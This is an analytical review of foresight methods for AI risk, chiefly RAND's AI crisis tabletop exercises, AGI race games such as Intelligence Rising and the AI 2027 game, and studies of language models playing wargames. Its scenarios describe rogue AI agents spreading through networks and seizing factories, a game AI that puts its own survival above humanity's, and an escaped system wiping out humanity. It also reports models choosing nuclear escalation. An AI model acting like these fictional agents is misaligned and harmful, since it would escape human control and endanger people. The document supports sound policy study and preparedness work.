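Defenders of the method reply that its valuable result is the record of why experts disagree, and that critics are wrongly judging it by the median, which is a by-product. The 2025 panel offers good support for this view. It gave low scores to the risk to the welfare of AI systems, which would have looked like a clear verdict without the members' comments. The comments showed that members had not known how to apply a scale designed for harm to people, and that some were rating harm to humans instead. Saeri and colleagues therefore left the scores out of their main charts and warned readers not to take them as a judgement that the issue is unimportant.

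Panellists also responded to one another, which separate interviews would not have allowed. After several blamed developers for discriminatory AI, another objected that a manufacturer held responsible for every knife crime would make only blunt knives, and that people determined to do harm would use clubs instead. Someone else complained that other panellists were overlooking how often users deliberately provoke toxic content. A regulator drafting liability rules could use these arguments regardless of the median.

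The reply holds only if readers can see the experts' reasons. The Millennium Project's staff condensed most of the comments, but printed participants' alternative governance models at length because shortening them would have been a "disservice". Saeri and colleagues published three to five excerpts for each risk and preferred comments that reflected a pattern across several experts. A reason that only one person gave was therefore less likely to appear, just as horizon scans remove lone observations. They did put the study's data online, where readers can look for experts who disagreed with the rest.

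## Crisis exercises: officials rehearse "the day after" an AI emergency

Tabletop exercises give people roles and a crisis to deal with. This recreates some of the pressure of a real emergency, when officials have a few hours, patchy information and colleagues whose departments have different priorities. Members of a Delphi panel, by contrast, answer alone and in their own time, and nobody asks them to act on their answers.

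RAND runs these exercises on advanced AI under the name Infinite Potential, and by October 2025 its staff had held 52 sessions using nine scenarios, according to Rich Girven, a member of the team. Players had spent more than 1,400 hours on them, which works out to about 13 people per two-hour session. Other organisations run similar events. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a crisis simulation at a symposium in Washington. Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that AI companies are planning for their own "day after".

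*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains why RAND uses exercises. It argues that the effects of AGI could be so large, and their form is so uncertain, that the US government will probably make policy during particular crises rather than settle it in advance. RAND therefore tries to find out what officials would need in a crisis, so that somebody can prepare it beforehand.

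### A format from the nuclear age

RAND borrowed the format from its own "Day After" exercises of the early 1990s. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) used them to examine the spread of nuclear weapons after the Cold War. In one series, players faced the loss of central control over the Soviet arsenal. In another, a regional opponent attacked an American ally in Korea with nuclear weapons. Each series led to a paper that laid out issues and options for a hypothetical president.

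In 1995 the Pentagon asked RAND to apply the method to cyberattacks, which few senior officials then understood. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes six sessions held between January and June with security officials and people from the telecommunications and computer industries. Players responded to a conflict with Iran over a threat to Saudi Arabia, set around the year 2000, in which computer networks inside the United States were also possible targets. They found that the government might not know that an attack had begun, or who was behind it. Thirty years later, players had the same problem in a RAND exercise in which the attackers were AI agents.

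### How a session runs

A session lasts two hours and needs 10 to 16 players but no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with many groups. In the best-documented sessions, players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on security. A facilitator chairs the meeting as the national security adviser. Each player speaks for a department but doesn't have to imitate the person who runs it.

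In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public information about a crisis, and answers questions. The facilitator then leads them through their objectives, a set of options RAND has written as if from their staff, and the likely consequences. The group ends with advice for the president. In the second turn, the crisis gets worse or takes an unexpected direction, and the players repeat the process.

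The facilitator then asks the players to look back at their first decisions. Some groups also do a kind of backcasting, in which they start from the disaster and ask what could have prevented or softened it. GO-Science suggests starting instead from a future that officials want.

RAND sets each crisis 12 to 18 months ahead and tells players to assume that technology, world politics and known weaknesses are otherwise much as they are today. This reduces the need for explanation and lets players draw on the laws and agencies they know, but it also makes the scenario slightly unrealistic. AI agents able to take over factories would probably arrive alongside better automated defences and much wider use of AI, so players who assume today's conditions may overestimate how helpless the government would be.

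Notetakers record the discussion. RAND analysts who watched the sessions later compare the notes and sort them into three lists. Key issues are the judgements that players' choices depended on, such as who had launched an attack. Capabilities are things players wished the government had, such as backup systems for water and power. Playbooks are plans they wished someone had already written. RAND publishes the lists in an after-action report, which summarises what participants did, asked for and disagreed about. Notetakers also record needs that players only implied, so the lists contain a good deal of RAND's own interpretation.

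### Robot Insurgency, turn by turn

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario, set in late 2025 or early 2026, four times over two months starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted much of the country, and a fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. Players must advise the president on how to respond, including whether to use force against suspected states or shut down digital systems.

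All four groups argued about the culprit, because the best response to one suspect would spoil the response to another.

| Suspect | Response players favoured | Consequence for relations with China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait | Confrontation |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | The United States wants China to join |
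| Rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | The United States urgently needs China's help |

Suppose the players thought there was a 50 per cent chance that China was responsible, 30 per cent that terrorists were, and 20 per cent that it was a rogue AI agent. A president who acted against China would have a 50 per cent chance of wrongly threatening a country whose help the United States wanted. Waiting for better evidence would make sense if the attacks had ended, but the players did not know whether they had, and their fear of more attacks pushed them towards aggressive and preventive action.

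Some measures made sense no matter who was responsible for the emergency. Players wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" options, a term Cass-Beggs and da Mota also use in their advice to Canadian officials.

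In the second turn, a week later, the government confirms that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take control of factories, and nobody knows what they want. All four groups now sought cooperation with China and wished the two governments had already set up a private channel for such an emergency. They also wanted to attack the agents but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.

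Many players doubted that any response would work once the agents had spread so far, and concluded that preparing for a crisis mattered more than decisions made during it. They particularly wanted a way to shut down selected machines instead of everything at once. To do that, the government would need to know which systems were in use, reach their makers, some of them abroad, and perhaps require physical switches, since a compromised robot might ignore a command sent over a network. When two groups discussed how to introduce such switches, players raised concerns about security and civil rights.

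Players in two groups also disagreed about what to tell the public. Some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines as a form of civil defence. Others replied that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. Neither group reached agreement, so an official drafting emergency messages would have to settle the question first.

The designers did a lot to make attribution the main finding. They hid the culprit in the first turn, included military options against suspected states, and invited players to discuss who was responsible. But it was the players who explained that the answer mattered so much because Washington could hardly mobilise against Beijing and ask for its help in the same week. Anyone can check that reasoning against the table, so it doesn't depend on the number of players or sessions.

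### A claim to AGI, a virus and an economic crisis

In another scenario, players had to judge a technical claim. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six sessions. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company announces that it has passed a performance threshold that it says amounts to AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

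Players could not tell whether either claim was credible, and wanted the government to be able to check. Many advocated more investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving the company access to sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed about what would happen if China got there first. Those who feared falling behind more than they feared AI wanted to slow China down or speed up American work. Those who worried more about safety would trade some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

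Players also disagreed about how quickly to act. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted to move fast enough to bypass the government's normal procedures. How much time they thought they had depended partly on how they defined AGI, and differing definitions also make experts' forecasts hard to compare. More intelligence about China would not have resolved the disagreement, because two officials could read the same report and still disagree if they meant different things by AGI. Governments could prepare for this crisis with little effort by agreeing on a definition.

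The exercise is better evidence of which beliefs go with which policies than of how many officials hold those beliefs. Its script opens with a Chinese race to AGI, which encourages participants to think in terms of competition. If it had opened with a serious accident in an American laboratory, more of them might have supported an agreement.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. RAND ran ten sessions with 119 officials, analysts and subject experts. Players debated whether AI only makes existing biological threats worse or changes their nature, and whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them. They also argued over when to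 threaten or use force, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security.

The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This is a sound no-regret measure, because it would also help against a natural pandemic. However, people who have just learned of an outbreak will wish they had been warned earlier. If the crisis had begun a month before the escape, with evidence that a group was using an AI model to design viruses, they might have ranked control of the models higher.

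The largest published set of sessions concerns the economy. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) draws on 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly and overwhelm safety nets.

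The 26 games began from the premise that advanced AI causes a severe economic disruption, so the players' agreement across them is little evidence of how probable such a disruption is. A labour ministry can use their warnings to see where it would be short of tools if one happened. In GO-Science's Augmented Growth scenario, by contrast, unemployment stays stable despite very capable AI. It would be useful to run the same players through both futures and see which measures they ask for in each.

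Girven also named Cyber Surprise, another of the nine scenarios, as a subject for a later report.

### Cabinet exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France

RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, developed a scenario about European governments' dependence on AI developers that they may not control. They based it on the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers.

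In the first turn, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded its developer, so acting against the company means admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. Ministers also cannot measure the model's risks themselves and must rely on the company's assessment, which may be biased. In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight competitor with few safeguards appears, and the government now has little influence over how people use it.

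The second turn tests the policies chosen in the first. A minister who had planned to make the developer restrict access finds that this does nothing about the open-weight rival, while better defences for hospitals and power stations help in both turns. The American players of Robot Insurgency learned in their second turn who had attacked them, whereas the Europeans learned which of their measures depended on having a company to negotiate with. The European design is more useful for deciding where to spend money.

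Shamir and colleagues say six issues dominated the discussions, but they list seven. One was how to decide when a series of cyberattacks becomes a national crisis. Officials had no agreed threshold, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. Another was whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or also with possible adversaries. Participants also saw that a crisis brings money and political attention, which a prepared government could use to build lasting institutions.

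Officials wanted to agree on thresholds beforehand, review how exposed critical systems are, and have their own technical staff to evaluate AI models. They preferred giving specific advice to the organisations most at risk over issuing broad public warnings. They also wanted international arrangements that governments can activate quickly, because negotiating during the crisis took too long. To get information from developers, they suggested attaching conditions to public funding and government contracts. This is practical because a government can write such conditions into its next contract without passing a new law.

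The demand for independent evaluation of AI came up in the European sessions, Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency, despite their different players and crises, which makes it one of the better-supported demands in the series. But the three exercises provide less independent support than they appear to, because RAND designed them all and each one left the government relying on someone else's account of a system. The AI Security Institute, which helped develop the European scenario, also evaluates AI models itself. The demand still makes practical sense, because a government that can't test a model has to believe its developer or guess.

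### Who was in the room

Smith and colleagues published a table of the players in Robot Insurgency. The totals below come from adding up its figures.

| Players | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
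| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| **Total** | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. All 33 took part in the first three sessions, alongside six people with government experience. The third session had one player with government experience, and nine of its 12 players were junior analysts. The accompanying text describes two groups with principals in familiar roles and two that mixed former principals with analysts, but the third session had no principals.

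Analysts can be as good as officials, or better, at identifying what a government lacks, and RAND deliberately sought a wide range of backgrounds because the effects of AGI are so uncertain. But analysts are poor substitutes for officials in showing how a real committee would behave, because they have no department to defend and may never have briefed a president.

Everyone in the fourth session was a current or former official, so any finding that Smith and colleagues report for all four groups also came from officials. These findings include the need to identify the attacker, targeted shutdowns and a private channel to China. The worries about public behaviour came up in only two groups, which Smith and colleagues don't identify, so it is unclear whether any officials shared them.

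Recruitment further narrowed the range of participants. RAND started with officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, added people from agencies that AGI might affect, and then followed recommendations from invitees and its own AI experts. Officials who consider the subject far-fetched were unlikely to be invited, though some of them would attend a real meeting and argue against acting.

### What the script decides

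Players in these exercises can't change what happens next. *Robot Insurgency* has the same second turn whether the group chose to shut down networks, threaten China or do nothing. Such exercises can therefore show what people want to do in a crisis, but not whether it would work. All four groups wanted to isolate compromised systems, and none learned whether this would have slowed the agents. In a wargame, players' choices drive events, and some tabletop exercises also use an opponent that responds. In *Red Kraken*, run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, members of two House committees played the American side against an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and past cyber operations.

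The designers can also plant a recommendation without meaning to. In the 1995 exercises, RAND introduced the idea of a "minimum essential information infrastructure", a protected core of systems, procedures and laws that would keep the country running under attack. Players liked the idea but were unsure how to achieve it, and the final recommendations included a study of its feasibility. A reader might assume that officials had come up with the idea themselves. The newer exercises carry the same risk when players receive options from their fictional staff.

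The review at the end of each session introduces hindsight bias. Once players know that an AI agent was responsible, they can easily see that a quick way to identify it would have helped. They would be less likely to notice a measure that would have helped against terrorists, because their version of the scenario had none.

RAND had no control group, so nobody can say how much the two hours of play added. A simple test would be to send the written scenario to similar people, ask each of them for a list of needs, and check what the groups found that the individuals missed. Experiments on Delphi panels suggest that asking people separately and combining their answers gives much of the benefit, at least for factual questions. RAND also made small changes to the script and the options between the four sessions of Robot Insurgency, which probably improved the discussions but meant that the sessions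 were not exact repeats.

Smith and colleagues propose something closer to an experiment. They would rerun Robot Insurgency with players who can quickly identify the attacker, or with better-protected infrastructure, to see how much each advantage helps. That would test the main finding directly, but only a clear result would be convincing. Suppose RAND held eight sessions and let players quickly identify the attacker in four of them, chosen at random. If all four of those groups avoided first-turn decisions that they later regretted, and none of the other four did, the probability of such a clean split by chance alone would be one in 70. If only three of the four avoided regrets, and still none of the others did, it would be one in 14, which leaves luck as a real possibility.

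### When one group's worry matters most

RAND compares notes from several sessions to find common issues, and reports whether a point came up in one group, two or all four. Counting groups is a reasonable guard against giving too much weight to one player's pet issue, but it is a poor measure of importance, as GovLab's scan of data policy showed when it set aside signals that only one institution had raised.

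Secure communications belong near the top of the list of needs, though players in only one Robot Insurgency session raised them. They pointed out that an AI agent spread through the world's networks would probably have compromised the telephone and internet systems too. If they were right, most of what the other groups asked for would fail, because the government couldn't safely coordinate shutdowns with companies, reassure the public or use its private channel to China.

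In their main takeaways, RAND's analysts list secure communications alongside backup systems and say many participants wanted them, although the detailed section attributes the demand for secure communications to participants in one session. The analysts' judgement that secure communications are important is sensible, but the wording obscures that it was theirs, which matters to readers who want to know what officials asked for. Analysts could avoid this by publishing two rankings, one by how many groups raised a need and another by how many other measures rely on it.

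### Preparedness, and evidence that anything changed

RAND has a good answer to several of these criticisms. Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness", so the exercises can be useful even though AI agents didn't attack Los Angeles in late 2025 or early 2026. They also don't need a representative sample of officials to identify gaps. If one player asks which water plants the government should disconnect first and nobody at the table knows, the question is worth following up regardless of who asked it.

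The answer justifies the choice of crisis better than it justifies the lists of gaps. A gap that players see may not exist, because the relevant plan may be classified or may belong to an agency that nobody in the room represented. Each item is really a question for the responsible department, and most of the questions are easy to ask. RAND could also measure preparedness by inviting the same officials back after a year, or by checking which of the missing plans have since been written.

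Exercises can also change how players see a threat, and planners should watch for this. Molander and colleagues noticed in 1995 that players' views of the size of the threat almost always shifted in the same direction during a session. The researchers' own views had shifted that way too, as they saw more hard problems without solutions the longer they worked on the subject. This shift educates players if the danger is real, but if the script exaggerates the danger, they take the exaggeration back to their departments.

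RAND's choice of scenarios matters because officials who play only disaster scenarios get no practice in judging whether a disaster is under way. For Robot Insurgency, its team deliberately emphasised the loss of control over AI. The study's donors included Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both prominent funders of work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings, but donors can still affect which subjects researchers have money to study.

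Evidence that any of the AI exercises changed a policy is hard to find. RAND lists what players wanted but names no law, budget or emergency plan that changed as a result. The closest possible example is the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee. Defence officials played Robot Insurgency in spring 2025, and Congress later ordered the Pentagon to create the committee, whose duties include assessing whether adversaries are pursuing AGI. Players of Two Moonshots had wanted a similar ability. This resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because lawmakers could easily have got the idea elsewhere.

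RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) combines observations from five of the exercises with interviews and published research to recommend what companies, insurers, unions and others could do about AI risks. Checking players' ideas against other evidence is better than relying on the exercises alone. But the interviewees and players judged whether the measures were feasible, and nobody has shown that they reduce risk.

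The 1995 exercises are a stronger case. Players widely agreed that the government needed one office in charge of its response to cyberattacks, and that it should sit in the Executive Office of the President. In 1998 President Clinton's Presidential Decision Directive 63 created a national coordinator for infrastructure protection on the National Security Council staff, which is close to what the players had asked for. But the directive came three years after the last session, and the sequence alone can't show that the exercises caused the change.

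RAND also did the 1995 study in support of a board on information warfare that the defence secretary had just set up, so someone in government was waiting for the recommendations. RAND started the Robot Insurgency and economic studies on its own initiative and published the results, so no official is obliged to respond. A department that sponsored a session could easily fix this by naming beforehand the person who must answer each item on the list and the deadline for doing so.

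## Games about the race to build advanced AI, and military exercises

RAND's crisis exercises follow a script, whereas in a game each side has to respond to the other's moves. If the American team blocks chip exports, the Chinese team may blockade Taiwan, and every team must then plan for a chip shortage. Games can therefore show how one side's reasonable move provokes a dangerous reply, which a script can show only if its writers foresaw it.

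Wargamers use the term adjudication for deciding the results of players' moves, such as whether a blockade works. In the simplest games the facilitator rules on the spot. Other designers compare the resources each side has committed, roll dice, or appoint separate umpires, known as a white cell, so that players are less likely to suspect the facilitator of bias. Whichever method they choose, it reflects their own assumptions about how the world works. For example, an umpire who rules that a chip ban makes an invasion of Taiwan more likely is making a claim about Chinese policy.

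An exercise's name doesn't reliably indicate its type. The two best-documented games about the race to AGI are called tabletop exercises, although players' moves determine what happens in both. Journalists called a US Army event a wargame, although its participants mostly took turns giving advice.

### A turn of Intelligence Rising

The game Intelligence Rising grew out of a role-play that researchers from Oxford and Cambridge first tried in July 2017. Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. The fullest account is *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025).

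In each turn, which represents two years, a team chooses two policy actions of almost any kind and divides its research capacity among projects. Teams don't learn each other's choices until all have committed, and a team can keep some of its choices secret even then. The facilitator resolves all the moves together.

Research follows a "technology tree", a chart of which discoveries a team must make before others. The top of the tree is "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. New AI products along the way cause problems such as disinformation, and unresolved problems lower a global stability score. The facilitator also tracks each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power.

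If the team playing the Chinese government secretly tries to steal Alphabet's research, the facilitator compares the two sides' cyber power, including any help Alphabet has arranged from the US government, and rolls dice. The theft can succeed even if the two sides are evenly matched. If it does, a team that was far behind may catch up without the others knowing.

Once a team deploys radically transformative AI, the facilitator rolls again to determine whether it is safe. Several teams often deploy in the same turn. Each system needs its own roll, and one unsafe system is enough to make the game end badly, so more competitors make a disaster more likely even if each is equally careful. If each system had a five in six chance of being safe (an invented figure), the chance that all were safe would be 83 per cent with one deployment, 69 per cent with two and 58 per cent with three.

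### What the players did

The paper covers 43 games, with almost 200 hours of play, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players. The facilitators filled in a record form for only 17 games and relied on memory for many of the others. Each of the three facilitators listed the patterns they remembered, and a colleague who had not run any games helped them group the answers. The paper therefore mostly reports its findings in phrases such as "in quite a few games" instead of counts.

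Companies in the games nearly always raced when research was public. They poached one another's researchers and told governments how much safety mattered, but put most of their effort into more capable AI and turned to safety just before deployment. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the chance to wait because of safety concerns, and no team took it.

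Players sometimes agreed to pause before anyone reached the top of the tree, and those games often ended better. But in the few games with a deal to slow down or develop AI jointly, the facilitator asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one party with a lot of research capacity said it would not.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game played in Paris by 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. On a turn when human-level AI was within reach, no team spent anything on safety research. In the game's 2027, one team released a system without being sure it was safe. It escaped human control and wiped out humanity.

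Taiwan came up often in the other games too. In about a third of the most recent ones, China invaded Taiwan to seize its chip factories, largely for computing power. The invasions set back the American companies but did not stop AI progress.

The most useful result is that in quite a few games the team in second place attacked the leader to prevent deployment, because it feared living under a rival's AI. Sometimes it attacked even after the leader had worked hard on safety. A government that worried only about whether its own system was safe would overlook this danger. The facilitators concluded that a good ending often requires an agreement that both political systems will keep their independence. Their reasoning holds regardless of how many games ended this way, because a state that expects to lose its independence has little to lose by attacking.

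### The AI Futures Project's game

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, starts its own game much later in the race. The original version begins in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms the best human programmers and China has stolen a copy. The group chose this moment because it considers its forecast much less reliable after that, when governments might take extreme measures. A session takes four hours and needs 8 to 14 players. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

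The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance advertised a later version in its *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*. Play begins in January 2028, and each half-hour turn covers one to three months. Players represent the US government, China, the press and public, the leading company and the AI systems themselves. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays everyone else, rules on contested actions, and rolls dice when the outcome is uncertain.

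The organisers had run the game more than 30 times when they described it on their website. Most runs end with superintelligence, all include cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few end in world war. They give no more precise figures. A table of the moves and ending of each run would let readers check, for instance, whether invasions of Taiwan were more common after an American chip ban.

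The AI is an especially hard role to play. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a game in which the player representing the AI rolled dice to find out what the system valued. The dice produced an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good. The AI was supposed to become far smarter than any human as the game went on, and Adler admits that a real superintelligence would have made better plans. The game may therefore understate what such an AI could do, and players could conclude that a strategy is safe because the human playing the AI failed to beat it.

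Other groups have built on the format. *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes a three-hour version about the future of animal welfare, with players chosen for their likely influence on the animal movement. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* describes a separate game, The Endgame, in which about 40 people played AI companies, investors and the Chinese government over three rounds. The reviewer found it extremely interesting but underdeveloped. Its designer was to present it to AI executives that week.

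### AI as a weapon and AI as the prize

The US Army held its second AI tabletop exercise at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026. According to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026), 14 senior cybersecurity executives from companies including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike attended the half-day event. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, helped design and moderate it.

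In the scenario, set in 2027, a crisis in the Indo-Pacific has become a cyberwar. The enemy uses AI to attack Army networks in waves that adapt to each defence faster than people can respond. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* reports that each executive suggested how to handle the attack and then took questions from officers and officials. There was no opposing team and no detailed simulation, so the exercise could not show whether the suggestions would have worked.

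Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, left the exercise with a list of 19 points, none of them a product. The biggest was that the Army needed to decide how much risk to accept from AI agents that act without human approval. His staff began work on a "continuum" that would give agents more freedom in wartime than in peacetime. The Army also planned to buy some existing tools with money it had already set aside and test them with two cyber defence units. It aims to start such pilots within 30 to 90 days.

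That is a faster and clearer route to action than RAND's AI exercises have had, because the officers who ran the event could act on its results. The first Army exercise, in September 2025, also led to a project to supply AI to front-line units, automate budgeting and manage supply chains. But the Army asked companies that sell AI tools which tools it needed, and their executives had an interest in recommending some. The premise also favored autonomous agents from the start, because if attacks come faster than people can respond, it makes no sense to recommend that a person approve every response.

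Google and Microsoft came to the Pentagon as advisers. In Intelligence Rising, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, can be teams with their own aims, and American companies often hide their actions from the US government. The Army studied AI as a tool in a conflict over something else, whereas players in the race games compete over AI itself. A company supplying the technology may therefore deceive the government, and a rival may start a war to stop its development.

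Armed forces need to plan for both, since one can lead to the other. An army that relies on a company's AI agents would be exposed if a rival stole the underlying model, as happens in many race games. The Army's scenario did not include this possibility.

No defence ministry or armed force appears to have published a game about AGI itself. The closest known example is classified. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, began a series of meetings in the White House Situation Room at which officials played out American and Chinese moves to see how an AI race might unfold. Sullivan told TIME that the Defense Department took part, but would not say how the exercises ended. Outside government, the research institute RAND has run hundreds of AGI simulations.

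Militaries interested in AI and wargaming mostly want to use AI inside the games. *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* (Wargaming Weekly, October 2026) reports on a Marine Corps tournament between people and AI, and a Naval War College conference on the subject. Given its duties, the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee would be a natural sponsor for a game about the race to build advanced AI. It could publish the rules and keep the moves secret.

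### When the rules come back as findings

Game designers have to make assumptions, and these can reappear at the end looking like discoveries.

| Game | Finding | Rule or premise that helps to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Governments are always catching up with companies | Companies create new problems unless governments act early |
| Intelligence Rising | Elections disrupt American strategy | The US team faces an election every two turns, decided partly by dice |
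| Intelligence Rising | Parties break their agreements | The facilitator asks each party in secret whether it will defect |
| AI Futures Project | There are always cyberattacks | China has already stolen the leading AI when play begins |
| Army exercise | AI agents may need more freedom to act | Attacks come faster than people can respond |

These findings may all be true, and the designers had reasons for their rules. But playing the game again adds no evidence for a result the rules already produce, so forty-three games in which companies outpace regulators support that claim no better than one does. The limit of two policy actions per turn has a similar effect, since a government that uses one on winning an election has only one left for two years.

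The refusal to delay deployment is stronger evidence because the players were free to choose. If about 40 teams independently could have waited and none did, the share of such teams that would wait is probably below 7 per cent. Many of the players also had more reason than most people to wait. In at least 10 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so.

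Even so, the result is weaker evidence about real companies than it seems. The game has formal victory conditions, and teams often reached the most advanced AI in the final turn, when waiting could no longer benefit them. Players were also portraying a company, so a safety researcher who plays Microsoft and deploys at once may be showing how they think Microsoft would behave, not what they would do if they ran it.

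The same problem affects the portrayal of countries. Players, most of whom came from Europe and the United States, made China at least as careful about safety as the United States. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that players were less comfortable in Chinese roles, and that even Americans struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. They also report that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president was usually very disruptive. Both China's caution and this disruption may reflect the players' opinions more than the real governments.

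The players were not representative of decision-makers. Groups usually heard about the game by word of mouth, and all five conference games took place at events of the effective altruism movement, where many members work on AI risk. The published breakdown of the other 38 groups includes AI companies, insurers, think tanks and students but has no category for governments or armed forces, though some may be among the three groups listed as "other".

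The three facilitators also designed the game, made the rulings and co-wrote the paper. They acknowledge that this pushed the stories in particular directions. In Paris, the moderator told players that a catastrophe was a matter of when, not if. This suited the game's stated aim of teaching urgency, but it makes the players' later behaviour poor evidence of what they would have done unprompted.

Organisers could measure how much the umpire matters by giving the written moves from one turn to several umpires, working separately, and comparing their rulings. If one umpire has China invade Taiwan and another does not, the frequency of invasions depends on who umpires the game. Changing a single rule and replaying the game would show how much that rule matters, but that would take dozens of sessions with busy people.

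### AI models as players

AI models can play the same game repeatedly at little cost, which makes them seem promising as players. Research on them has so far mostly concerned nuclear crises, and the models have often escalated. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* reports that all five models in a 2024 study escalated, sometimes to the point of using nuclear weapons. The most aggressive model was the only one not trained with human feedback.

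Kenneth Payne of King's College London had AI models play war games against one another for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). According to Slashdot's *AIs Can't Stop Recommending Nuclear Strikes In War Game Simulations*, the models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and they chose from actions ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model surrendered, and Payne found that models used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, which works out as 20 of the 21 reported in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026).

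Researchers disagree about why AI models escalate in these games. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the text that models learn from, which they think contains far more reasoning about coercion and nuclear strategy than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect the design of the games. In their game, two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute avoided war, and did so again when one received more tactical weapons. Nuclear strikes began only after League and Dawson told that state to settle the dispute on its own terms.

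They played only a few games of each version, and admit that these cannot settle the question. Unlike Payne's players, theirs began without assigned goals and could describe any move instead of choosing from a list. A fair test would use the same models to play all four combinations of goals or no goals and a list or free choice. Playing 30 games of each, 120 in total, would show whether either feature matters.

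Other experiments show how easily the results change. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) found that two simple, non-technical changes by the user greatly reduced escalation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models an identical game and changed only the language of the instructions. Several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but will answer if the question is part of an academic game. In that game a launch destroys the opponent and wins, so a model that launches may just be trying to win, and its move is weak evidence of what it would advise a government to do.

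*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and other senior officers, in a crisis over a drilling platform near Svalbard. Its moves were coherent enough to divide the allies over how to respond, but experts on Russia found it too rational and restrained, and it never made a nuclear threat. Wolfe points to the instructions, which penalised escalation, and to training text that favours measured, consensus-style answers. Panda and Reddie use training text to explain the opposite behaviour, so it can't fully explain both.

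Until researchers know why AI players behave as they do in a race to AGI, they should not treat that behaviour as a sign of how governments or companies would act. AI players can still help designers find which rules matter. A designer could have models play a race game hundreds of times with and without victory conditions. If the models raced only when the rules rewarded winning, the designer would have good reason to test that rule on people, who may respond differently. Human sessions would still be necessary to show how people reason under pressure, which the blog post *The Models Learned Escalation From Us* (2026) argues is the purpose of a wargame.

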